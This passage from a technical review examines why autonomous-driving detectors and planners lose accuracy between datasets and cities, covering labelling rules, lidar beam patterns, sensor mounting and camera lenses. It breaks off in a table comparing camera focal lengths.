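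Resampling changes which recordings go into the training or test set without altering the recordings themselves. It can control for factors such as night scenes or the amount of training data. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) counts combinations of driving situations in nuPlan's data from Boston and Singapore. On average, each combination occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the Boston data and more than 2,000 times in the Singapore data. A planner trained on the Boston data therefore has fewer examples of most situations to learn from, and may do worse in Singapore partly for that reason. Training the Boston and Singapore planners on equal numbers of each situation would remove this difference, but would mean discarding much of the Singapore data.

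Resampling can only balance what somebody has recorded and classified. The categories in *What Did I Learn?* did not cover 1,618 cases in Boston and 5,457 in Singapore, and those may well include the most unusual and city-specific situations.

### Replacing part of the output with the truth

Oracle substitution replaces one part of a model's output with the true value and measures how much the final result improves. Suppose a planner's collision rate in a new city is 0.5% when it relies on its own detections, and 0.2% when it receives the true position of every object. Errors in detection then account for 0.3 percentage points, and the remaining 0.2 must come from prediction, planning or the test itself.

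*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses this approach to study why vehicles behave differently in simulated and real tests. It compares runs in which the vehicle is given the true positions of obstacles with runs in which it must detect them. It also tests how well the vehicle follows a fixed path, a task that involves no perception. In the Singapore simulations of Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, the planner failed in more than half of the scenarios even though it had true positions throughout.

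For a detector, researchers can replace one property of each predicted box, such as its size, with the correct value. The result may depend on what else is wrong with the box. If a box is too short and a metre out of place, correcting only its length or only its position may not raise its IoU above 0.7, although correcting both would. The size and position errors would then each appear harmless when tested separately.

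Oracle substitution shows which stage or output fails, but not why. A detector may miss vehicles because the lidar is sparse, the vehicles are unfamiliar or the sun is low, and giving the planner the vehicles' true positions corrects the error in all three cases. The method works best with a same-rig split, which at least rules out a change of sensors as the cause.

### Statistical attribution

Statistical methods are meant to divide a loss among its causes without new recordings or simulations. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) separates the loss due to changes in the mix of inputs from the loss due to changes in the relationship between input and correct answer. Its method compares two places only on inputs that occur in both.

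Here is an invented example for a planner trained in Boston, with scenes sorted into three kinds:

| Kind of scene | Share in Boston | Share in Singapore | Error in Boston | Error in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary street, day | 80% | 40% | 0.5 m | 0.6 m |
| Busy junction, day | 20% | 40% | 1.1 m | 1.5 m |
| Night | 0% | 20% | none recorded | 1.8 m |

The average error is 0.62 m in Boston and 1.20 m in Singapore, a gap of 0.58 m. The method first builds a shared mix of scenes. Each kind gets a weight proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are its shares in the two cities, so a kind that is missing from either city gets no weight. Here the shared mix is two thirds ordinary streets and one third busy junctions. The gap then divides into three steps:

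- With Boston's errors, going from Boston's mix to the shared mix raises the average from 0.62 to 0.70 m. This 0.08 m comes from meeting difficult but familiar scenes more often.
- With the shared mix, going from Boston's errors to Singapore's raises it from 0.70 to 0.90 m. This 0.20 m comes from doing worse in the same kinds of scene.
- With Singapore's errors, going from the shared mix to Singapore's mix raises it from 0.90 to 1.20 m. This 0.30 m comes mainly from night scenes, which the planner had never met.

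Each step suggests a different remedy. Giving more weight to busy junctions in the Boston training data might fix the loss at the first step. The middle step probably requires data from Singapore, but it still combines the effects of road layout, vehicles and driving habits. The last step requires night recordings, which needn't come from Singapore.

Cai and colleagues sort inputs into the three kinds by training a second model to predict which place each input came from. Inputs that it can't place confidently count as shared. They tested the method on a program that predicts from census data whether someone has a job. The program was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a changed relationship between input and answer. That was correct, because the researchers had deliberately left out education, which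 differs between the states. Adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. Similarly, if a camera detector isn't given its focal length, a new lens could look like a change in the correct answers.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values to divide a loss among more than two causes. It estimates the results for combinations of factors missing from the data by reweighting the source data to resemble them. In one test, the researchers removed some older patients from a set of Midwestern intensive care records to create a known cause of error. A model trained on the remaining records predicted deaths less accurately in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the extra error to age, and a new model trained with more older patients had a 36.6% smaller drop in accuracy.

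This method requires knowing which variables influence which, and having measured all of them. Zhang and colleagues show why the direction of influence matters with two versions of an example, one where the inputs cause the answers and one where the answers cause the inputs. The model's error rises by the same amount in both, but the correct attribution differs, and in general data alone can't show which version is true. For a driving dataset, the variables to measure would include things like how long drivers in each city wait before they honk.

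Both methods also need the two places to share some similar inputs, which is a serious obstacle when the rigs differ. A model could probably tell a KITTI scan from a Waymo scan by its pattern of points alone, whatever the street looked like, which would leave almost no shared inputs to compare. Zhang and colleagues did apply their method to tissue images from five hospitals, and they attributed most of the loss in accuracy to changes in the images and little to changes in how the images relate to the diagnosis. But they treated each image as a single variable, so they couldn't separate the effect of a hospital's equipment from that of its patients, as a driving study would need to separate the rig from the city.

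Neither paper tests a driving model. A same-rig split would be the natural place to start, because differences between sensors would no longer identify the city. Cai and colleagues note that their method can also group data by recorded details instead of by the inputs. For nuScenes, these details could include the time of day and the weather, which would help show how much of the loss in Holland Village is due to darkness.

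## How much of the loss between datasets comes from labelling?

A detector can score lower on a new dataset even if it detects objects just as well. During training, it learns the rules its training dataset was labelled by. If the new dataset was labelled differently, some detections that would have been correct by the training dataset's rules count as errors.

Differences in labelling rules cause a loss when researchers train on one dataset and test on another, and they can easily mistake this loss for an effect of location. A company that keeps its own labelling rules when it enters a new city avoids it.

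Labelling rules can be hard to find. *AutoExpert* (Ma, Hua and Kong, 2025) reports that, among established lidar datasets, only nuScenes and PandaSet have released their official annotation guidelines. The others have published instructions for users of their benchmarks, which may contain less detail about how annotators made their decisions.

### Which class an object belongs to

KITTI has separate classes for cars, vans and trucks. Waymo's dataset documentation, *Perception*, lists only four classes of 3D box: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. Kennerley, Schönlieb and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging Annotation Gaps* that Waymo's vehicle class covers five classes in Cityscapes, a set of European street images, and nine in nuImages.

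Suppose a detector trained on KITTI is tested on a Waymo scene with seven cars, two vans and a truck. It was trained not to count vans and trucks as cars, so it reports only the seven cars, all with perfect boxes. Waymo labels all ten as vehicles, so the detector's recall is 70%. In the other direction, a detector trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI reports a truck as a car, which counts as a false positive.

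Pickups are a particular problem because datasets label them differently. The Ford F-Series was the best-selling vehicle in the United States, and Wang, Chen and colleagues note that Argoverse labels it as a car while nuScenes labels some of them as trucks. Voxel51's *Step 4*, a tutorial on labelling with KITTI's classes, groups pickups with trucks, although KITTI's own annotators may have labelled them differently.

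Labels for bicycles differ even more. Waymo's annotators draw one box around the bicycle and its rider and label it a cyclist. nuScenes also uses one box for both, but labels it a bicycle. Cityscapes uses a separate box for each. Seen from the side, a rider might fill 0.7 by 1.4 m, and the rider and bicycle together 1.8 by 1.8 m. If a detector trained on Cityscapes draws a perfect box around the rider, that box has an IoU of only 0.30 with Waymo's cyclist box. At a threshold of 0.5, it counts as both a miss and a false alarm, even though the detector located the rider correctly.

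### Where the box ends

A small difference in how datasets draw boxes can combine with a detector's own errors to make it miss a car. *Annotation Instructions*, from the driving-data labelling company Kognic, gives the example of a rule that 3D boxes around cars should leave out the side mirrors. If a car is 1.8 m wide without its mirrors and 2.1 m with them, a detector's box that leaves them out has an IoU of 0.86 with a label that includes them, which passes KITTI's threshold of 0.7. But if the detector's box is also 10% too small in both length and height, the IoU falls to 0.69 and the car counts as missed. The IoU would be 0.81 if both boxes left out the mirrors.

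Padding a box lowers its IoU more when the object is small. A 10 cm margin on every face of a car 4.5 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall gives an IoU of 0.76 with a tight box. The same margin around a pedestrian 0.6 m wide, 0.6 m deep and 1.7 m tall gives 0.50, which is KITTI's threshold for pedestrians. Equal padding on every side would not change a detector's AP on nuScenes, which depends only on the centres of boxes, but it would lower the benchmark's combined score, which also counts size errors.

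Some labelling rules do move the centre of the box. Liao, Acuna and colleagues (2024) found in *Transferring Labels to Solve Annotation Mismatches Across Object Detection Datasets* that Waymo's boxes for construction vehicles include hydraulic arms, while those in nuImages leave them out. For an excavator with a body 4 m long and an arm reaching 3 m ahead of it, including the arm moves the centre 1.5 m forward, enough to fail two of the four nuScenes distance limits.

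The nuImages annotators estimated the full extent of partly hidden objects in camera images, but Waymo's camera boxes cover only the visible part. If a van hides half of a car, a nuImages-trained detector that correctly predicts a box around the whole car gets an IoU of only 0.5 on Waymo.

### Which objects get a label

Waymo does not label parked bicycles, which nuImages includes. Waymo also marks some areas, such as the far side of a highway, as "no label zones". Its scoring code requires information on which detections overlap these zones. If researchers convert the labels to another format and lose the zones, every car that a detector correctly finds across the highway counts as a false alarm.

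Requiring a minimum number of lidar points for a label would have a similar effect. If one dataset labels any car with a single point and another requires ten, a detector trained on the first will report cars with too few points to be labelled in the second. Software can label even heavily hidden objects perfectly, as Liao and colleagues found in Synscapes, a set of computer-generated street scenes. They warn that detectors trained on many such labels may report things that aren't there.

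Distance limits matter too. Waymo cuts its main lidar's data off at 75 m, and Wang, Chen and colleagues dropped all labels beyond 70 m to make their five datasets consistent. To define easy cases, they used a limit of 30 m instead of KITTI's requirement that a car be more than 40 pixels tall in the image. Cameras with longer lenses or higher resolution show distant cars at that height, so the pixel requirement admits harder cases in the other datasets.

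The choice of which cars count as easy changed the measured loss by about 12 points. With the 30 m limit, the KITTI-trained detector scored 73.4 points below the Waymo-trained one on Waymo's easy cases. With the pixel rule, it scored 10.6 and the Waymo-trained one 71.7, a loss of 61.1 points.

Some of the loss may also come from differences in map labels. Waymo's maps record lane centres, lane boundaries, road boundaries, crosswalks, speed bumps, stop signs and driveway entrances. Another dataset might store the painted line between two lanes once, as a divider, while a lane-based map stores it twice, as the edge of each lane. A model that draws the line once would match only half of the lane-based map's labelled edges. Converting a map can also introduce errors, as happened with Boston's road edges.

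### How a merged class makes cars look bigger

Merging classes also changes the average size of a "car". Here is an invented street with 100 vehicles:

| | Number | Length | Width | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 80 | 4.40 m | 1.80 m | 1.50 m |
| Vans | 12 | 5.20 m | 2.00 m | 2.10 m |
| Trucks | 8 | 8.00 m | 2.50 m | 3.20 m |
| Average of all 100 | | 4.78 m | 1.88 m | 1.71 m |

If two datasets describe the same street, but one labels only the first row as cars and the other labels all 100, the cars in the second appear 38 cm longer and 21 cm taller.

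Labelling differences matter here because Wang, Chen and colleagues concluded that car size was the main obstacle to moving a detector between their datasets. According to their supplement, they put trucks, buses and similar vehicles into a separate truck class for Argoverse, nuScenes and Lyft. They couldn't do this for Waymo, whose boxes have only one vehicle class, so its trucks and buses count as cars. They point out that such differences can lower scores even between datasets from similar places with similar sensors.

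Labelling trucks as cars doesn't explain most of the difference in length between datasets. Waymo's "cars", which include trucks, average 4.80 m, but Lyft's average 4.73 m with trucks and buses removed, and KITTI's average only 3.89 m. The labels in the other four datasets are on average 0.78 m longer than those in KITTI, which was recorded in Germany. Cars sold in the United States were longer than those sold in Germany by a similar amount, 0.75 m on average.

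Height is less certain because of vans. KITTI separates them from cars, while nuScenes includes them with cars, and the conversion has no van class. On the invented street, adding only the vans to the cars raises the average length by 10 cm and the average height by 8 cm. The real gaps between KITTI and the other datasets are 78 cm in length and 20 cm in height, so vans could explain a fair part of the height gap but little of the length gap.

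Labelling probably affects width most. KITTI's boxes are on average 37 cm narrower than those in the other datasets, but the average widths of cars sold differ by only 14 cm. Waymo's boxes are 18 cm wider than the average car sold in the United States, but 35 cm shorter. Labelling trucks as cars would make the boxes longer as well as wider, so mirrors or padding seem more likely to explain the extra width. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that most boxes fit tightly around the car's lidar points, which they took as evidence that the cars themselves differ. This is evidence against padding, but a box that includes the mirrors can also fit tightly. The sales figures are also several years newer than KITTI's 2011 recordings, which could explain some of the mismatch.

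The car-size finding therefore still holds, but matching a detector's boxes to the target dataset's average size corrects for labelling differences as well as bigger cars. These include whether boxes cover mirrors, how much padding they have and which vehicle classes are merged. Researchers can't tell from the improvement in score how much each contributed. Waymo's newer point-by-point labels distinguish cars, trucks and buses, so researchers could use them to separate the merged class and recalculate the averages.

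### Scoring human labels under another dataset's rules

Liao and colleagues measured label mismatch directly. They had expert annotators take images from one dataset and resize or remove boxes to follow another dataset's rules. They then scored the original human labels against the new ones, as if the originals were a detector's output, using mean average precision (mAP), here averaged over classes and a range of IoU thresholds.

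| Original labels | New rules | Images | Original boxes per image | New boxes per image | mAP of original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, ten classes | nuImages | 114 | 6.85 | 4.95 | 24.4 |
| Mapillary Vistas, cyclists | Waymo | 125 | 2.11 | 0.87 | 11.1 |
| nuImages, cyclists | Waymo | 150 | 1.42 | 0.14 | 24.3 |

Mapillary Vistas is a large set of street photographs. A detector that had learned the original labelling policy perfectly would score about this low under the new one. These scores are somewhat too low, because human labels have no confidence scores to rank doubtful boxes below good ones. The last row is based on only about 21 cyclists.

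The type of mismatch varied. Nearly all the nuImages errors under Waymo's rules were boxes around things that Waymo doesn't label, such as bicycles parked on the pavement. Between nuScenes and nuImages, which share the same sensors and have similar instructions, the main problem was the size and position of the boxes. The 2D boxes for nuScenes came from projecting its 3D boxes onto the image, which often produces a rectangle larger than the visible object. (The fall from 6.85 to 4.95 boxes per image may be misleading, since 6.85 is also the average for the whole of nuScenes and the sample could simply have had fewer objects.)

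### What mismatched labels do to a detector

Liao and colleagues also trained camera detectors on a mixture of two datasets. They either left the added dataset's labels unchanged or used a program to convert them to the target dataset's labelling rules. Each cell gives the mAP of two common detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN.

| Target dataset | Added data | Target data only | Added labels unchanged | Added labels converted |
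|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuImages | nuScenes | 27.7 / 30.9 | 31.2 / 41.3 | 34.8 / 42.6 |
| Cityscapes | Synscapes | 19.5 / 25.8 | 26.9 / 38.7 | 29.3 / 39.7 |
| Waymo, cyclists | Mapillary Vistas and nuImages | 19.3 / 23.6 | 22.2 / 31.1 | 25.1 / 32.7 |

Even mislabelled data added 3 to 13 points, and converting the labels added another 1 to 3.6. For YOLOv3 on nuImages, the gain from conversion rose to 6.2 points when a box needed an IoU of 0.75 to count, as one would expect if many mismatches are at the edges of boxes.

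These gains are probably smaller than the loss that label mismatch causes in zero-shot transfer, because the detectors had also trained on target labels and could learn the target's labelling rules from them. The conversion was also imperfect: on the hand-relabelled nuScenes images, it raised the mAP of the labels from 24.4 to 44.4, still far from a match.

Converting labels also worked better than two methods that train a detector to treat images from both datasets alike. In two of the test scenarios, it beat one by an average of 1.6 mAP and the other by an average of 1.24. This is some evidence that labels can matter as much as the look of the images, though the result would be the same if the two methods aligned the images poorly.

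Kennerley and colleagues extended the idea to datasets with different class lists, in work later published as *Mind the Gap* at CVPR 2026. They took 3,000 images each from Cityscapes, nuImages and Waymo. With each dataset in turn as the target, they converted the labels of the other two to its rules. AP rose from 55.2 to 59.6 on Cityscapes, from 39.2 to 41.5 on nuImages and from 44.6 to 47.9 on Waymo.

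Those gains combine the effect of extra images with the effect of converting their labels, because the first score in each pair comes from a detector trained only on the target's images. In a closer comparison, a detector trained on the target labelled the extra images, ignoring their human labels. Converting the human labels instead scored 2.7, 0.9 and 2.3 points higher. The experiment has no detector trained on the unconverted labels, so it shows that converted labels are useful but not how much harm the original ones would have done.

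Both groups tested 2D detection in camera images. The 73.4-point gap between KITTI and Waymo is for 3D boxes from lidar, and it is still unknown how much of that gap comes from labelling. Liao and colleagues relabelled only 389 images for their comparison. Researchers could get a first estimate by relabelling a similar number of Waymo scenes under KITTI's rules, then testing the KITTI-trained detector against both sets of labels.

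## How much do lidar beams, density and mounting matter?

A lidar records a point wherever one of its beams hits something, so two lidars on the same street can give a detector very different sets of points for the same car. In most comparisons between public datasets, the lidar changes too.

### How many points land on a car

In a spinning lidar, each beam has its own fixed vertical angle, so it traces one line across an object. KITTI's lidar has 64 beams that cover 26.8 degrees vertically. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are 26.8 / 63 = 0.425 degrees apart. At 30 m, the gap between them is 30 × tan(0.425°), or about 0.22 m, so six or seven beams hit a car 1.5 m tall. The table repeats this calculation for other lidars, using the fields of view that Eskandar and colleagues list.

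| Lidar | Beams | Vertical field | Gap at 30 m | Lines on the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, roof | 64 | 20° | 0.17 m | about 9 |
| KITTI | 64 | 26.8° | 0.22 m | 6 or 7 |
| KITTI, every second beam | 32 | 26.8° | 0.45 m | 3 or 4 |
| KITTI, every fourth beam | 16 | 26.8° | 0.89 m | 1 or 2 |
| nuScenes | 32 | 40° | 0.68 m | about 2 |

At twice the distance, half as many lidar scan lines hit a car and each line puts half as many points on it, so the car gets a quarter of the points.

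Papers disagree about the nuScenes lidar's vertical field of view, but −30 to +10 degrees is the right range. Eskandar and colleagues give that range, and Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR-CS Dataset*, list it for the Velodyne 32E, the model that nuScenes used. Wang, Chen and colleagues give −16 to +11 degrees, which would put three lidar lines on the car instead of two.

Assuming that beams are evenly spaced is also a simplification. Wang, Chen and colleagues point out that the 64 beams of Argoverse's two stacked lidars come in very closely spaced pairs. Each pair covers little more of a car's height than a single beam would.

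The number of points along each line depends on how often the laser fires as it turns. *CMD* (Deng, Ye and colleagues) gives the specifications of three lidars mounted on one vehicle. Assuming even spacing, the 128-beam lidar would put about 80 points on the back of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall at a distance of 30 m. The 32-beam lidar has only a quarter as many beams but would still put about 56 points there, because it fires twice as often per turn and covers a narrower vertical field. The third is a solid-state lidar, a cheaper and more compact type that scans only the area ahead, and it would put about 260 points there.

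### Removing beams from KITTI

Eskandar and colleagues trained nine detectors on full KITTI scans, then tested them on scans with half or three quarters of the beams deleted. Nothing else changed. These are the 3D AP scores for Voxel-RCNN, a detector that divides space into small blocks called voxels:

| Beams in the test scans | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 80.9 | 56.9 | 60.5 |
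| 32 | 77.0 | 56.7 | 50.2 |
| 16 | 56.1 | 27.2 | 24.6 |

The 64-beam scores come from *Uni3D* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) because Eskandar and colleagues show theirs only in a chart. The two groups trained the detector differently, so a gap of a few points between the first two rows means little. The fall at 16 beams is much too large to dismiss as a training difference.

As a reference, Eskandar and colleagues trained another detector, PV-RCNN, on scans with the same number of beams as the test scans. They also trained a version on 64-beam scans, with a random half or three quarters of the beams removed from about half of the scans.

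| Test | Trained on 64 beams | Trained on the test's beam count | Trained on 64 beams with random thinning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 beams, cars | 77.6 | 81.5 | 82.7 |
| 32 beams, pedestrians | 54.0 | 51.8 | 61.3 |
| 16 beams, cars | 54.1 | 72.7 | 71.6 |
| 16 beams, pedestrians | 27.1 | 53.1 | 51.6 |

At 16 beams, a detector trained on randomly thinned scans finds pedestrians about as well as the detector trained on 64-beam scans does at 32 beams. Most of the loss therefore comes from the mismatch between training and test scans, and training on thinned scans removes nearly all of it. This is a best case, because the thinned training scans have exactly the same pattern as the test scans.

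Eskandar and colleagues attribute the mismatch to empty voxels. With fewer beams, more of the voxels in a vertical stack are empty than in the detector's training data. Taller voxels should reduce this difference, and in their tests they did, usually raising the detection score by 3 to 7 points at 16 beams.

Beam thinning was already an established remedy. LiDAR Distillation, a 2022 method, thins the training scans in stages, and the detector trained at each stage teaches the one trained on the next, sparser scans. In the comparison by Eskandar and colleagues, it raised the SECOND detector's car score on 16-beam scans from 50.7 to 65.1. Random thinning without a teacher reached 65.3, and training on 16-beam scans reached 68.3.

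The type of error can suggest its cause. Moving to a sparser lidar mainly made the detectors miss objects, while moving to another location mainly caused false alarms. Adjusting for object size removed many of these false alarms.

### From sparse to dense

In the KITTI test, moving from 16 beams to 64 is much easier than moving from 64 to 16. Every detector that Eskandar and colleagues trained on 16 beams scored higher on 64-beam scans than on 16-beam scans, and most came close to the score of a detector trained on 64 beams. The extra lidar points seem to make objects easier to recognise, even for a detector not trained on such dense scans.

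Real datasets show something similar. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a detector on nuScenes that scored 17.1 in bird's-eye view (BEV) on nuScenes cars 30 to 50 m away, but 69.4 on Waymo cars at the same distance. They concluded that sensor quality matters more in testing than in training. But a detector trained on Waymo scored 87.5 on those Waymo cars, so training on nuScenes still lowered the score by 18 points.

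This makes lidar density an unlikely explanation for most of the 73.4-point loss from KITTI to Waymo. Waymo's roof lidar puts more scan lines on a car than KITTI's does, so the model moves from sparse to dense data. Density is a much more likely explanation when nuScenes is the target.

### Where the beams point

The results differ when the lidars have different vertical fields of view. Fang, Zhou and colleagues scanned real streets, added computer models of vehicles and people, and simulated several lidars in the same scenes, all 2 m above the road. The scores below are for CenterPoint, averaged over five classes, with the in-target reference in bold.

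| Trained on | Tested on 64 beams | Tested on 40 beams | Tested on 32 beams | Tested on 16 beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 beams | **78.0** | 76.9 | 41.9 | 27.7 |
| 40 beams | 77.5 | **77.2** | 42.1 | 29.3 |
| 32 beams | 51.2 | 55.1 | **56.9** | 43.8 |
| 16 beams | 17.4 | 26.1 | 48.7 | **47.6** |

Going from 64 to 40 beams lowers the score by 0.3 points, but going from 64 to 32 lowers it by 15. Fang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the 64-beam and 40-beam lidars having similar distributions of beam angles. Both probably concentrate many beams near the horizon, where distant cars appear.

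Going from 16 to 64 beams lowers the score by 60.6 points, the largest loss in the table. The same change caused almost no loss in the KITTI test, but there the 16 beams were a subset of the 64. Here they come from a different lidar, which points its beams at other angles. Going from sparse to dense therefore seems to be easy only when the beams point in similar directions.

Matching the beam angles to the target lidar's recovers most of the loss. Fang, Zhou and colleagues thinned the 64-beam training scans by keeping only the beams closest to those of the target lidar. PV-RCNN's score rose from 39.9 to 52.3 on the 32-beam lidar, against a reference of 53.5, and from 27.5 to 44.9 on the 16-beam lidar, against 46.3. Correcting for average object size did not improve the score, as expected when the objects are identical.

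Thinning helps much less between real datasets. When PV-RCNN moved from Waymo to nuScenes, random thinning raised its car score from 20.4 to 24.0, far below the reference of 37.9. Eskandar and colleagues treat this move as mainly a change of sensor, because cars in the two datasets are similar in size. They attribute the remaining loss to the sensors' different vertical fields of view. They may be right, but the cities and labelling rules also differ. Thinning the Waymo scans to match the beam angles of nuScenes would be a better test.

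### Real lidars on one vehicle

Deng and colleagues avoided simulation by recording the same streets with their three lidars at once. They fixed the sensors close together, synchronised them to within a millisecond and labelled the objects jointly. The next table gives Voxel-RCNN's average score for cars, trucks, pedestrians and cyclists, again with references in bold.

| Trained on | Tested on 128 beams | Tested on 32 beams | Tested on solid-state |
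|---|---|---|---|
| 128 beams | **26.4** | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| 32 beams | 6.3 | **26.6** | 13.3 |
| Solid-state | 6.9 | 14.1 | **30.1** |

Every change of lidar lowers the score by 12 to 21 points, about half the reference score or more. The scores are low even though a detected car needed an IoU of only 0.5 to count.

The worst results are on the 128-beam lidar, so a dense target is not necessarily easy. Deng and colleagues trace this largely to intensity, the recorded strength of the returning laser pulse at each point. The 128-beam lidar records it on a scale from 0 to 512, while the others use 0 to 256. For a model trained on solid-state lidar and tested on the 128-beam lidar, converting the intensities to similar distributions raised the score from 6.9 to 17.1, while thinning the scans instead raised it only to 9.2.

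About half of that loss therefore came from the scale of the intensity values and had little to do with beams. A team could avoid that half by converting intensity to a common scale before training, or by leaving intensity out.

Even after all the corrections, the detector trained on solid-state data scored 17.5 on 128-beam data, 9 points below the reference. Solid-state lidars also arrange their points differently; the one on this vehicle scans in a zigzag, which shifts points slightly sideways. In *CL3D*, Peng, Zhu and Ma (2022) had already identified the change between spinning and solid-state lidars as a large gap.

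More recent work suggests that how a model is trained also affects how well it works with a new lidar. Rist, Triess and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion*, studied networks that assign a class to each lidar point. They combined many scans into a fuller model of the street and trained a network to predict it from a single scan. In some setups, the network then did better on lidars it had never seen. A network that learns only from the points in one scan may learn the sensor's pattern along with the shapes of objects.

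### Mounting height and the origin of coordinates

A higher lidar sees over more obstacles but has a larger blind area around the vehicle. If the lowest beam points down at angle θ from height h, it reaches the road at a distance of h / tan θ. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) tested roadside lidars at two heights. Raising a 128-beam model, whose lowest beam points 24.85 degrees down, from 1.5 to 2.5 m enlarged the blind radius from 3.24 to 5.40 m. The shadow behind a car, where no beam reaches the ground, shrank from about 10.0 to 4.6 m. The number of points on distant cars hardly changed, so a modest change in height should matter mostly at close range.

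Height can lower accuracy far more by shifting the coordinates. Some datasets measure height from the lidar and others from the road. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues shift KITTI's points by 1.6 m and nuScenes' by 1.8 m to put the origin on the road. If a detector trained on unshifted KITTI data receives scans measured from the road, everything appears 1.6 m too high. If the detector still recognises a car 1.5 m tall but draws the box at KITTI's usual height, the box lies entirely below the car. Its 3D IoU is then 0, even if it matches the car exactly in BEV.

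The detector may not receive points from the whole car. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues list a standard KITTI range that discards points more than 1 m above the origin. If the origin is on the road, this removes the top third of the car.

A much smaller vertical offset is enough to make a detection fail. If a box has the right size but is d metres too high or too low, its IoU with a car 1.5 m tall is (1.5 − d) / (1.5 + d), which falls below KITTI's threshold of 0.7 once d exceeds 26 cm. The 20 cm difference between KITTI and nuScenes gives an IoU of 0.76, which passes. But if the box's length is also 10% too short, the IoU drops to just under 0.70 and the car counts as missed. The offset would not affect AP on nuScenes.

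An error like this could be mistaken for a problem with car height, because both lower only the 3D score. But it probably doesn't explain the gap from KITTI to Waymo, because Wang, Chen and colleagues recovered most of that loss by correcting the sizes of the boxes without moving their bottoms.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also trained Voxel-RCNN on KITTI and Waymo together. It scored 26.9 on Waymo vehicles when the datasets kept their own coordinate ranges and 74.8 when they shared one. The ranges also differed in length and width, and the second detector had other improvements, so the gain can't be credited to height alone. A test on KITTI and nuScenes with a shared range came closer to isolating height. Moving both datasets' origins to the road raised the nuScenes car score from 20.5 to 28.4 but lowered the KITTI cyclist score from 59.9 to 42.4. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues suspect that a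 single shift works poorly for classes with few examples.

### Moving the lidars around the vehicle

Placement studies usually compare layouts to find the best one. *Investigating the Impact of Multi-LiDAR Placement on Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compared layouts modelled on those of self-driving companies in the CARLA simulator and found differences of up to 10% in average precision. *Is Your LiDAR Placement Optimized for 3D Scene Understanding?* (2024) searched for better layouts and found ones that outperformed all the standard layouts it tested. These results show how much a good layout can improve performance, but not how a detector trained on one layout performs on another.

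*Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025) tested that directly, using data from two vehicles in the same region of Japan, labelled under the same rules. The robotaxi has a 128-beam lidar on the roof and 16-beam lidars around it. The bus has 40-beam and short-range 64-beam lidars at the front, rear and front corners, because a roof lidar would leave large blind spots beside such a tall vehicle. A CenterPoint detector trained on the robotaxi's data scored 53.1 on the bus's data, while one trained on the bus's own data scored 62.0.

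Most of this 8.9-point loss seems to come from one class, buses. The robotaxi's detector scored 36.4 on buses, while a detector trained on data from both vehicles scored 86.6. On the other four classes, the two detectors averaged 57.2 and 58.9. Tanaka and colleagues blame the sensor layout for the poor score on buses, but even in the robotaxi's own data, its detector scored only 49.7 on them. Adding the bus's data to the training set raised that to 66.4, so the robotaxi's data may contain too few useful examples of buses.

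Further training on 10% of the data from the bus's layout removed nearly all of the overall loss, bringing the robotaxi's detector to a score of 61.8.

The effects of larger viewpoint changes are harder to interpret. *Perspective Invariant 3D Object Detection* (Liang, 2025) presents more than 51,000 lidar frames from a car, a drone and a four-legged robot. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) notes that moving between such machines changes the viewpoint, motion, scanning pattern and surroundings together, so a lower score can't be attributed to mounting alone.

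## How much do camera lenses and mounting matter?

Unlike a lidar, a camera doesn't measure distance directly; it only records which direction light came from. A camera-based detector has to estimate distance from clues in the image, and how those clues relate to distance depends on the lens and the camera's position. If either changes, the detector may still recognise every car but get all their locations wrong.

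### Getting distance from one image

One clue is apparent size. In *Geometry-based Distance Decomposition for Monocular 3D Object Detection*, Shi, Ye and colleagues (2021) use the standard relation for a pinhole camera, an idealised camera without lens distortion:

z = fY / y

Here z is the distance to the object in metres, f is the focal length in pixels, Y is the object's real height in metres and y is its height in the image in pixels. If f is 1,270 pixels, a car 1.5 m tall that appears 95 pixels tall is 1,270 × 1.5 / 95 = 20 m away.

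Another clue is where the object meets the road. On a flat road, nearer objects touch the ground lower in the image. Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM3R*, give the formula for a level camera:

z = fH / (v − v0)

H is now the camera's height above the road. The object meets the road at pixel row v, counted from the top of the image, and v0 is the row of the optical centre, where the horizon lies. If the same camera is 1.5 m above the road, a car 20 m away meets the road 95 pixels below the horizon.

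Many detectors learn to output distance directly from examples instead of using either formula. *MonoCInIS* (Heylen, De Wolf and colleagues, 2021) explains that such a network links position and scale in the image to real distance, and so learns the properties of its camera. If every training image comes from one lens at one height, "95 pixels tall" and "20 m away" always occur together, and nothing in the training data teaches the network to separate them. The MonoCInIS detector avoids this by predicting only an object's size and where points on its box fall in the image. A separate calculation then uses the known lens to find the distance.

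### What a different lens does

Detectors usually resize images, so focal length matters only relative to image size. Kumar (2025), in *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection*, doubles the focal length and divides it by the image height, which gives 3.82 for KITTI and 2.82 for nuScenes. At 20 m, a car 1.5 m tall fills 2.82 × 1.5 / (2 × 20) = 10.6% of the height of a nuScenes image. The same car fills that share of a KITTI image at 27 m. A model trained on KITTI that estimated distance only from apparent size would therefore place the nuScenes car 7 m too far away.

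The error would be much larger on Lyft's images. *Towards Model Generalization for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the fields of view below, and the Lyft focal length is calculated from Lyft's field of view.

| Dataset | Vertical field of view | Normalised focal length | Where a KITTI model would place a car 20 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 29° | 3.82 | 20 m |
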